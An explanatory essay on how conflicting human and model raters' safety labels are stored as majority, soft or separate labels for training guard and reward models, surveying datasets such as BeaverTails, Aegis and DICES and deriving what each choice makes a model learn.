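# Training safety models on majority labels when raters disagree

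## How do raters' conflicting safety labels become training data?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text that helps someone commit a crime, insults a group of people or gives dangerous medical advice. Developers try to prevent this partly by using other models to judge text. A guard model runs alongside the chatbot and classifies whether a user's prompt or a model's output breaks a safety policy, a written account of what counts as harmful. It can block either one. A reward model is used earlier, to help train another model. It learns from comparisons between outputs to give each output a score, which developers use in that training. Both guard models and reward models learn from examples that somebody has already judged.

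A rater is a person or, increasingly, another language model. (Many papers say "annotator" or "labeler".) In the simplest case, the rater reads one output and labels it safe or unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) represents each rater as a function that takes in text and returns 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Different raters have different functions, and their labels often conflict because someone misread the task, the policy is vague, or people hold different values. A training set usually has room for only one label per example, so its builders have to decide what that label should be.

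### One output, five raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot names two products and the gas they give off. Three of five raters call the reply unsafe because it could guide someone who wants to make the gas, while the other two call it safe because the same warning is on the bottles. The unsafe share is the fraction of raters in a stated pool who call an output unsafe, which here is 3/5, or 0.6.

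One option is to store only the majority label, the one that more than half of an output's raters chose. Here that is "unsafe", and the dataset doesn't keep the two dissenting labels. The reply therefore gets the same label as a bomb recipe that all five raters flagged.

Another method is to store the fraction of raters who chose a label. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6, used as the training target in place of a hard label of 0 or 1. A soft label shows how close the vote was but not how many raters voted. Three raters out of five and sixty out of a hundred both give 0.6, though the vote of a hundred is much better evidence of what a wider population thinks.

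The dataset can also keep all five labels, each as its own training example with the same text. This preserves the whole vote, and also who cast each vote if the dataset records the raters' identities. But an output with five raters then appears five times in training, so it has five times the influence of an output with one rater unless the developer corrects for it.

Five raters are a small sample, whichever of these records is kept. If 60% of a large population would flag the reply and raters are drawn from it at random, a panel of five will produce the majority label "unsafe" only about 68% of the time and "safe" the rest of the time.

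### From a stored label to a working model

During training, a guard model reads the text and gives a probability *p* that it is unsafe. The training procedure compares *p* with the stored label *y* and adjusts the model so as to shrink a penalty. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ *y* · ln *p* + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*) ]

With a hard label, one of the two terms is zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the stored answer. This loss is close to zero when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is 0.6 times the loss for a hard "unsafe" label plus 0.4 times the loss for a hard "safe" label.

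Suppose the model gives the three-of-five output a probability of 0.9. Under the majority label the loss is 0.11, which leaves little to correct. Under the soft label the loss is 0.98. With separate labels, the loss is 0.11 for three of them and 2.30 for the other two. The same prediction is therefore scored as nearly perfect or rather poor depending on how the dataset's builders recorded the raters' labels.

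Soft labels are used in practice. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) trained a classifier on DICES, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, using three ratings per conversation. Their target was the fraction of the three ratings that were "unsafe", and their loss was the one above. They counted "unsure" as not unsafe, which shows that even a fraction depends on how someone decides to count doubtful answers.

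To decide which text to block, the operator needs a decision threshold, the value of the probability *p* above which the system treats text as unsafe. A common default is 0.5, but the operator can choose another value, and the choice can greatly change the error rates. Liu and colleagues give error rates for one of their models, after some adjustment of its scores, on a test with 41 unsafe conversations. At a threshold of 0.5, the model missed 99% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged none of the safe ones. At 0.2, with the same scores, it missed 21% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones.

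We can read *p* as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the frequencies they should predict. Anyone who calls a model calibrated needs to specify which frequency they mean. A *p* of 0.6 for the reply about cleaners could mean that 60% of raters would call it unsafe, or that 60% of all outputs the model scores at 0.6 break the policy. These frequencies can differ because, if the policy plainly allows safety warnings, the reply breaks no rule, however many raters flag it. Liu and colleagues calibrated their models to raters' judgements, shifting all the scores by a constant fitted to judgements from a separate set of raters.

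Reward models start from a different question, namely which of two outputs is better, or safer. The answer is still a binary label, since the rater picks either the first or the second. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, make this explicit and write the loss for their reward model as one for binary classification:

loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred output − score of the other)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a large lead for the preferred output becomes a probability near 1. If five raters compare two replies and three find the first one safer, the developer can again record a win for the first reply, record 0.6, or keep all five comparisons. Conflict is, if anything, more frequent with comparisons. In the BeaverTails data, raters agreed 82% of the time on whether an output was safe and 61% on which output was less harmful.

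### What the builders of safety datasets do

Oesterling and colleagues write that current practice typically settles disagreement by majority vote. That is a fair generalisation, but the papers behind the best-known datasets describe messier practices, and in some of them the vote is the least important step.

BeaverTails is a collection of provocative questions with a chatbot's answers. Raters check each question and answer together against 14 kinds of harm, and the pair counts as safe only if it is clear of all 14. The smaller release, of about 30,000 pairs, has one rater per pair, so it cannot show disagreement between raters. For the larger release, Ji and colleagues report 333,963 labelled entries for 99,734 distinct pairs, with 3.34 raters per pair on average. They don't describe a vote to settle conflicting labels. They did reduce disagreement earlier, by sampling at least a tenth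 of each batch of labels and rejecting batches that matched their own judgement less than 90% of the time.

The released BeaverTails files do not support Oesterling and colleagues' use of the dataset as an example of majority voting. Liu and colleagues audited one release and counted 33,396 rows for 11,088 distinct pairs, of which 3,075 (28%) appeared with both a safe and an unsafe label. The release does not identify the raters, but each row is most likely one rater's verdict. If so, a developer who trains on every row is training on individual raters' labels, perhaps unintentionally. If the developer instead keeps only the first row for each pair, the label for a disputed pair depends on the order of the file.

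In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) labeled the training and test data of their WildGuardMix dataset differently. GPT-4 alone labeled most of the 86,759 training items. To check its labels, the researchers had people label 500 items, and GPT-4 matched the people's voted label on 92% of items for harmful prompts but only 82% for harmful responses. For the test set, three people judged each of 1,725 pairs of prompt and response, and the majority label became the reference. Raters could also answer "unsure", and the researchers removed items on which no two raters gave the same answer. This made the test cleaner but also removed some of the cases that would be hardest for a guard model.

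Nvidia's Aegis datasets let raters choose "Needs Caution" when they are not sure whether a conversation is safe. For *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) collected at least three labels for each conversation from a team of 12 raters. They then trained a "defensive" guard model that counts "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a "permissive" one that counts it as safe. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) always counted it as safe and took a majority vote on each conversation. This choice can determine the majority label. If three raters answer "Safe", "Needs Caution" and "Violence", the majority label is safe when "Needs Caution" is counted as safe before the vote, and unsafe when it is counted as unsafe.

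Raters may also have voted on something other than what the model needs to judge. The Aegis raters judged whole conversations, and a conversation may be unsafe because of what the user asked, even if the chatbot refused. So for conversations that people had voted unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote separately on the response. On WildGuard's test of responses, a model trained on the language models' votes reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for one trained on the whole-conversation votes. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall (the fraction of unsafe items that the model flags) with the fraction of its flags that are correct.

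*AEGIS2.0* uses "at least three" raters, which will sometimes mean four, and four binary votes can tie. It gives no rule for ties, so users of the data have to choose their own. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) takes the majority vote for prompts with several raters' labels and counts a tie as unsafe.

### When the raters are language models

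In the newer datasets, language models do most of the rating, and sometimes one model's judgments override the earlier labels. For *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) gathered public safety datasets and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every item again, with spot checks by the researchers. The model changed 21% of the labels on 48,218 texts, 9,738 from violation to pass and 341 from pass to violation. Avinash and colleagues treat the old labels as mistakes, often caused by keyword matching, and many of them probably were. But such a lopsided change could also mean that Gemini applied a more lenient standard than the earlier raters, and relabelling with a single model can't distinguish between these explanations.

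More often, several models vote on the label. *PlanGuard* (2026), a guard model for the step-by-step plans of robots and similar agents, learns from the majority label of three model judges. On a 1% sample, that label agreed with the consensus of three human experts 96.0% of the time. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also uses three models, but they choose from three levels (safe, potentially harmful and harmful), so the vote can still tie if each model picks a different level. It excludes these ties when it measures how consistently the models vote.

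Other teams keep the doubtful cases as a third class. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, had several of Alibaba's Qwen models label data for a training set of 1.19 million examples and combined their answers by a vote. The team then trained strict and lenient versions of the classifier and marked an example "controversial" wherever the two disagreed. Whoever runs the final model chooses whether to count that class as safe or unsafe. For the largest version, counting controversial prompts as unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and counting them as safe gives 0.81. On the first Aegis dataset, counting them as unsafe gives the higher score, 0.91 compared with 0.76. The builders of the two datasets evidently used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

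Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, created a similar third class using a different method. They started with 1.9 million labeled examples and had one language model, GLM-5.1, relabel them. They kept the examples whose new label matched the old one and had the same model judge the rest three more times. If all three judgments agreed on a new label, human experts either confirmed it or discarded the example. If the judgments split two to one, the example was labeled "Borderline". Because the three votes come from one model answering the same question repeatedly, a split shows that the model's answers are inconsistent, but it is much weaker evidence about whether five different people would have disagreed.

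The table sets these practices side by side. A dash means that the published account of the labelling does not settle the point.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Rule | Ties | Individual labels released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, larger release: Ji and colleagues | 3.34 people on average | No vote | Do not arise | Apparently, as repeated rows |
| WildGuardMix, training set: Rao and colleagues | One model for most items | That model's label | Do not arise | Only one label exists |
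| WildGuardMix, test set: Rao and colleagues | 3 people | Majority | Item removed | – |
| Aegis 1.0: Ghosh and colleagues | At least 3 people | "Needs Caution" becomes unsafe or safe | – | – |
| Aegis 2.0, conversations and prompts: Ghosh and colleagues | At least 3 people | Majority; "Needs Caution" becomes safe | – | For some prompts, by a later user's account |
| Aegis 2.0, responses in unsafe conversations: Ghosh and colleagues | 3 models | Majority | Cannot occur | – |
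| Qwen3Guard: the Qwen Team | Several models | Vote, then "controversial" where strict and lenient models differ | – | – |
| DT-Guard: Liu and colleagues | Older label plus one to four runs of one model | Match kept; unanimous change goes to experts | Two-to-one split becomes "Borderline" | – |

The last column matters because anyone who has the separate labels can compute a majority label or a soft label from them at any time, and can try different rules for ties or for "unsure". The separate labels can't be recovered from the combined one. For example, a developer who receives the reply about household cleaners labeled only "unsafe" can't tell whether three raters chose that label or all five did.

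## Why do raters disagree about whether an output is safe?

A developer who keeps all five labels for the reply about household cleaners can see that two raters dissented, but not why. What the developer should do next depends on the reason. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: rater mistakes, a policy whose wording allows several readings, and differences in values.

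### Three causes and what each calls for

Raters often make mistakes by judging the wrong thing. In the DICES conversations, raters had to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Users were trying to provoke the chatbot, so a user's message is often vile while the reply is harmless. Some raters consistently flagged such conversations anyway, apparently because they were judging the whole exchange. Clearer instructions, training and checks on raters' work can fix this without changing the policy.

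Raters can also disagree because the policy is ambiguous. Suppose a policy bans "offensive language" and a reply quotes a slur to explain its history. Two careful raters can give opposite labels without either making a mistake, because the policy doesn't address quotation. More training won't help if the trainers don't know the answer either, so someone has to rewrite the policy.

Raters can also understand a rule and still disagree about what is harmful. For example, one BeaverTails reply lists common sexual positions for a user who asked about them. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the conflicting labels on such replies to different views of sexual content. A clearer rule would tell raters which label to enter, but they would still disagree about what the rule should be. For such conflicts, Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation about how to accommodate the different views.

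An ambiguous policy is often hard to tell apart from a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for outputs which "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A developer could define these vague terms, but any definition would favour some people's idea of equality over others'. Likewise, a developer who allows the quoted slur has decided that explaining the word is worth some hurt to readers. Raters may all follow the new rule even if some of them disagree with it.

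### A rulebook or the rater's own view

The meaning of a disagreement also depends on what the raters were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "prescriptive" labeling, where raters apply a rulebook and set their own opinions aside, from "descriptive" labeling, where they give their own view, as in a survey.

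In an experiment on how instructions affect agreement, 60 people in three groups of 20 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked for personal feelings and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The third group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15, no higher than in the group asked for personal feelings.

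This was a small experiment on tweets, but a lot of safety labeling resembles what its third group did. A developer who gives raters a sentence or two about harm may believe the raters are applying a policy when they are mostly reporting their own views.

When raters follow a detailed rulebook, a split vote means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap, and the developer can look for either. When raters give their own views, a split may reflect a difference of opinion that the developer wanted to learn about, or it may be a mistake, and there is no correct answer to check it against. Röttger and colleagues add that reducing such labels to one, by majority vote or otherwise, defeats the purpose of collecting them.

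Each approach has drawbacks. A rulebook makes one view visible, so outsiders can challenge it, but somebody has to choose that view. No rulebook covers every case, however long it is (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021), so raters fill the gaps with their own judgment. A survey of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item, far more than the three or so that safety datasets typically use.

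Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with three human coders on texts from 14 political science papers. The models disagreed with the coders mostly on texts where the coders also disagreed with each other. The models also disagreed among themselves much more on those texts than on others. Clearer coding rules reduced disagreement among the coders and among the more capable models. The study didn't cover safety judgments, but its results suggest that when a model disagrees with a human label, it is often a sign that the case is hard.

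### What raters write about their labels

Reading raters' comments is one way to find out why they disagree. For *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The raters left optional comments on about 17% of their ratings, 5,372 in all. A third of the raters wrote none, so the comments overrepresent people who had something to say.

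Raters were confused about what to judge, as they were in DICES. Many judged the prompt although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. Some knew the difference, like the one who wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Some raters also saw harm in technical faults. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a distorted face in a different image as harmless. The instructions didn't mention image quality, so it is hard to call either rater wrong.

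The study also asked each rater how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it, two questions that most safety tasks merge. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The gap between the two groups was 0.39 when they answered for themselves and 0.19 when they answered for others. If a task asks only whether an image is "harmful", raters have to choose which question to answer, and that choice could explain part of the apparent difference in values.

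Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the moral concerns in the comments. They found slightly lower agreement where raters expressed concern about care for others or about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust. The result for purity deserves little weight because, in a test on texts that people had labeled, GPT-4o found only 20% of the cases involving purity, and 69% of the cases it reported were wrong.

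### The DICES dataset

Most of what researchers know about group differences in judging chatbots comes from DICES, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It has far more raters per conversation than usual and records their demographics. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. The smaller part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 of its American raters. The researchers recruited these raters to balance age and ethnicity, then excluded 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

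Each DICES-350 rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and one "yes" was enough to make the conversation unsafe for that rater. Two raters can therefore both count as saying "unsafe" for unrelated reasons. The rule also magnifies the effect of occasional mistakes. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, would flag about 15% of safe conversations.

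Even so, the crowd was more lenient than the experts. A trust and safety specialist also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and the reverse was true in 4%. The experts write rating guidelines for a living, so they may have caught violations that the crowd missed or applied a stricter standard than most people hold. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

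The choice of raters can change how often an output is called unsafe. In one conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. It was called unsafe by 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

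### How large are the group differences?

They picked that conversation as an illustration, and the gaps across the whole dataset are smaller and less clear-cut. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measured whether members of a group agree with each other more than with everyone else. They scored both kinds of agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, then divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means the group has a shared outlook. To test whether a result could be luck, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratio.

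| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

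Neither gender nor age alone made a significant difference. The five combinations of race and gender in the table did, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The nine White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so they didn't share a view of safety as a group.

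The absolute numbers matter more than the ratios because agreement within every group is low, at most 0.24. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people who share a race and gender, and knowing a rater's group doesn't help much to predict how that person will label a given conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that their method can't separate disagreement worth preserving from disagreement caused by poor rater training.

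Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 101,286 ratings from 252 people. They used multilevel models, a form of regression that gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, so that one very strict rater or one very nasty conversation isn't mistaken for a group effect. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (2024), the published version of this work, reports that race and gender had only moderate effects separately but stronger ones in combination.

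In 2023, Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. That estimate is imprecise. In the 2024 results, the term for being both East Asian and a woman is −0.78, with a 95% credible interval from −1.46 to −0.13, so the effect could be anywhere from very large to slight. Other terms in the model partly offset this one, so the 53.5% figure probably overstates the whole gap. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to flag a conversation, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous raters in total.

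Age had a more certain effect. Younger raters flagged more, according to the model's coefficients and the paper's discussion, although one sentence in the results mistakenly states the reverse. This is consistent with *GRASP*, because an age group can flag more often than others without its members agreeing on which conversations to flag. The trend doesn't hold for every conversation. For example, more of the older raters than of the youngest flagged the reply about the lynching tree.

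Adding combinations of race with other traits barely improved the model, raising the share of variation explained by demographics and the set of conversations from 28.1% to 29.7%. Groups may also differ for reasons other than values. South Asian women seemed to flag more than White raters, but Homan and colleagues observe that these women may have lacked cultural context for some of the conversations on which the two groups differed most. Nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India, so the analysis can't separate ethnicity from country.

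*Whose View of Safety?*, a study of AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts, also reports significant differences in perceived harm between demographic groups. These differences vary with the context.

### Reading a rater's rules from past labels

Oesterling and colleagues look for the reasons behind disagreement by fitting a small, readable model, which they call an annotator policy model, to each rater's past labels. They treat it as an approximation of that person's private policy. They don't ask raters to explain their labels because explanations cost money to collect and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Language models' explanations are also doubtful.

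GPT-4o first went through BeaverTails and listed words and phrases relevant to safety. Removing near-duplicates and merging related items ("bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition") left 483 concepts. Software that measures similarity of meaning then marked which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The marks are meant to record only facts, such as that a text mentions a weapon, and not whether the mention is harmful.

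The researchers then fit one of two simple models to each rater's labels. One gives every concept a weight of zero or more and flags a text if the weights of its concepts add up to a threshold. The other is a list of rules and flags a text that matches any of them. When GPT-4o was the rater, the rules included "weaponry" alone, and "substances" together with "drug consumption methods". Both models treat a text as safe unless it contains concepts that count against it.

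Most of the tests used five language models as raters. Any two of them disagreed on 10 to 20% of BeaverTails items, including replies about how to make a floor slippery and how much drug mules earn. Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree even more often. But they prompted the models only for "safe" or "unsafe" and gave them no policy, so the models had to use their own standards. Detailed guidelines would probably reduce the disagreement, as they did for Röttger's raters.

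The policy models predicted the five raters' labels on unseen items with 71 to 83% accuracy on the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, and 74 to 80% on WildGuardMix. They predicted BeaverTails' own labels with 90 or 91% accuracy. The paper's summary reports more than 80% for language-model raters, but only three of the five reached that on BeaverTails. Accuracy also doesn't show how many flags were missed. For one rater, Qwen3-4B, the rule list caught only 47% of the BeaverTails items that the rater had flagged.

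Two other checks support the method. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit flagged texts to remove the concepts that had counted against them. On most of the edited texts, the policy model and the rater gave the same label. Some edits were poor tests, though, because they only added a note that the scene was fictional.

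Oesterling and colleagues found the raters who were judging the user's messages in DICES by comparing each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or that asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, though the experts had labeled these replies safe. The researchers class both patterns as policy ambiguity, since the policy doesn't settle whether changing the subject is enough. The patterns could also reflect different values about how firmly a chatbot should object.

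The researchers then fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. The Millennials' rules flagged a conversation in which a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters flagged a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, and raters with less education did not. Most groups had rules that marked some conversations unsafe even though the overall majority had called them safe. A guard model trained on the overall majority label would not learn that these groups consider those conversations unsafe.

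This finding is good evidence that the majority label hides patterns, but weaker evidence that those patterns reflect values. The analysis describes 123 raters, so it seems to include the 19 who were excluded from DICES for poor work. With only 350 conversations, a rule can fit a few of them by chance. The comparison also counts only what a group flags and the overall majority passes, not the reverse. Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claim about identity, and say that their models show what raters disagree about but not why. They suggest adding the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's model, so that it also covers what those groups consider harmful. This would also add any mistakes common in a group, and could only make the model stricter.

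### What a two-to-one split can tell a developer

Suppose three raters judge a reply and two call it unsafe. Three votes are a very weak sample of opinion. If we start by assuming that any proportion of the wider pool of raters is equally likely to call the reply unsafe, then after these votes there is a 95% probability that the proportion is between 0.19 and 0.93, and a 31% chance that most of the pool would call the reply safe.

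The split is even weaker evidence of why the raters disagreed. Suppose all raters understand and accept the policy, but each makes a mistake on one item in ten. Three of them will split two to one on 27% of items. Three randomly drawn raters will split just as often if nobody makes mistakes but, on every item, one rater in ten reads the rule differently or has different values. Even with a hundred raters per item, the developer would know the share of raters who consider it unsafe much more precisely, but still not know which of these situations produced that share.

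The majority label also depends on who the three raters are. If a developer drew them from the 25 White raters of the lynching-tree conversation, the majority label would be "unsafe" about 29% of the time, compared with about 79% for three of the 23 Black raters.

A developer can't tell from the votes alone why raters disagreed. They can show the dissenting rater the same reply some weeks later, since people are more likely to repeat a judgment they believe in than a mistake. They can also check whether that rater dissents on similar replies, or have each rater record which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that raters usually don't record the rule, and proposes storing it with the label. If the three raters who flagged the reply about household cleaners cite a ban on instructions for making poisons, and the two who passed it cite an exception for safety warnings,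 the developer can see that the rules conflict and decide which takes priority.

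## What does a model learn from conflicting labels?

A model trained on the raters' labels learns a probability, whatever the reason they disagreed. That probability depends on how the developer stored the labels, and we can calculate it exactly for a single input.

Suppose the developer has unlimited training data and a model flexible enough to fit it, and each rater is drawn at random from a large pool. For a given input, such as the reply about household cleaners, *p* is the fraction of the pool that would label it unsafe, and *q* is the probability the model gives to that label.

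### Separate labels and soft labels

Each separate label for this input is "unsafe" with probability *p* and "safe" with probability 1 − *p*. The average cross-entropy loss per label is therefore

L(q) = −[ p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q) ]

To find the best prediction, take the slope of this loss with respect to *q*:

dL/dq = (q − p) / [ q · (1 − q) ]

The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls while *q* is below *p*, reaches its minimum at *q* = *p*, and rises after that. If 60% of the pool would flag the reply about cleaners, the model does best by predicting 0.6. Its loss is still 0.673, because no single prediction can match both labels. Predicting 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693.

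Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reach the same result by splitting the loss into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, the entropy H(*p*), measures how much the raters disagree, and training can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the raters' proportions and is zero only when *q* = *p*.

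A soft label leads to the same prediction as the separate labels, because its loss is the average of their losses. Some developers use the KL divergence as the loss instead, as in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), which fits a language model's answers to those of people in different countries. The KL divergence is lower than the soft-label loss by a constant, H(*p*), so it has the same slope and reaches its minimum at the same prediction.

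Five raters may split four to one on this reply, giving a recorded fraction of 0.8, even if the pool would split 60 to 40. But across many similar replies the recorded fractions average out to *p*, and so does the model's prediction.

### Majority labels

If the developer keeps only the majority label, the same derivation applies to a different event. The label is now "unsafe" whenever most of the *m* raters say so, and the model learns the probability of that. For an odd number of raters it is

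S_m(p) = Σ C(m, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (m + 1)/2 to m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *m* raters say unsafe. With three raters and *p* = 0.6, the probability that exactly two say unsafe is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the probability that all three do is 0.6³ = 0.216. The model therefore learns to predict 0.648. With five raters it learns 0.683, with twenty-five 0.846, and with a hundred and one about 0.98.

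The pool's opinions are the same in all four cases. The prediction moves towards certainty only because the majority of a larger panel is more likely to match the majority of the pool.

| Unsafe share in the pool | Learned from separate or soft labels | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 | under 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.017 |
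| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.846 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |

Both kinds of model can be perfectly calibrated, but to different frequencies. The first predicts the share of raters in the pool who would flag an output, while the second predicts how often a panel of *m* raters would vote to flag it. Someone who reads the second model's 0.846 as "85% of people find this unsafe" overestimates that share by 25 percentage points.

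Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a version of this for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the input and converts the sum into a probability. They assume that each rater's chance of saying "unsafe" follows such a model, with the same weights for all raters. A model trained on all the labels recovers those weights. One trained on majority labels gets the weights right relative to each other, but makes them all too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Going from 25 raters to 100 would therefore roughly double the weights and push every prediction further towards 0 or 1.

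### When the two models make the same decision

Under the assumptions so far, the two models flag the same outputs at a decision threshold of 0.5. If the pool is evenly split, a vote by an odd number of raters is equally likely to come out safe or unsafe, so S_m(0.5) = 0.5. The probability of an unsafe verdict, S_m(*p*), rises with *p*, so it is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is.

With an even number of raters, the majority label can depend on the rule for ties. Suppose four raters judge each output and a tie counts as unsafe. An output that 40% of the rater pool would flag is then labeled "unsafe" 52% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on these majority labels flags the output, while a model trained on each rater's own label doesn't.

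The models also flag different outputs when the operator chooses another threshold. An operator who considers a missed unsafe output worse than a false alarm may flag everything scored above 0.2. Suppose 30% of the pool would call an output unsafe. The model trained on separate labels gives it 0.3 and flags it, while the model trained on the majority of five raters gives it 0.163 and does not. A model trained on the majority of three would give it 0.216 and flag it.

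So a threshold of 0.2 sets a different standard for each panel size. The model trained on separate labels flags outputs that more than 20% of the pool consider unsafe. For models trained on majority labels, that cutoff rises to about 29% with three raters, 33% with five and 42% with twenty-five. An operator who switches datasets but keeps the old threshold unintentionally changes the policy.

In principle this is easy to correct. S_m always rises with *p*, so it keeps outputs in the same order, and the operator can calculate the unsafe share from the model's prediction. To flag outputs that more than 20% of the pool would call unsafe, the operator of the majority-of-five model would set the threshold at S_5(0.2), which is 0.058. But this works only if every output had the same known number of raters. In BeaverTails the number varies from pair to pair, so a single conversion wouldn't fit majority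 labels made from that data.

The correction also becomes less reliable when only a small share of raters would flag an output. If five raters vote, an output that 1% of the pool would flag is labeled unsafe about once in 100,000 times, and one that 5% would flag about once in 860. A model needs an enormous amount of data to learn that difference. If it trains on each rater's label separately, it has to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 20.

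Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* that a correction after training works fairly well. They trained a model on the most common of five raters' labels for the severity of cyberbullying, then adjusted its outputs to match the proportion of raters who chose each label. This removed most of the improvable error. However, making the model less confident, using only the majority labels, removed about half of the improvable error. The model had been overconfident even as a predictor of the majority vote, which S_m doesn't account for.

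### When the model can't tell outputs apart

Real guard models have limited capacity, so they fail to distinguish some outputs that raters would judge differently. The two training methods can then produce different classifications even at a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a small guard model can't distinguish two kinds of reply about mixing chemicals. Two thirds of the replies explain the mixture in some detail, and 70% of the rater pool would flag them. The other third are plain warnings, which 5% would flag. The model has to give both kinds the same probability, and its best prediction is the average of what it would have predicted for each.

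With separate labels, the average unsafe share is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.48, so the model passes all the replies. With the majority of five labels, S_5(0.7) is 0.837 and S_5(0.05) is 0.001, so the average is 0.56 and the model flags them all.

Each model does what its labels reward, since flagging everything matches the majority label on 56% of replies, while passing everything matches 52% of the individual raters' labels. Choosing between the two datasets therefore also means choosing whether to count each reply's majority vote once, however close it was, or to count every rater's label.

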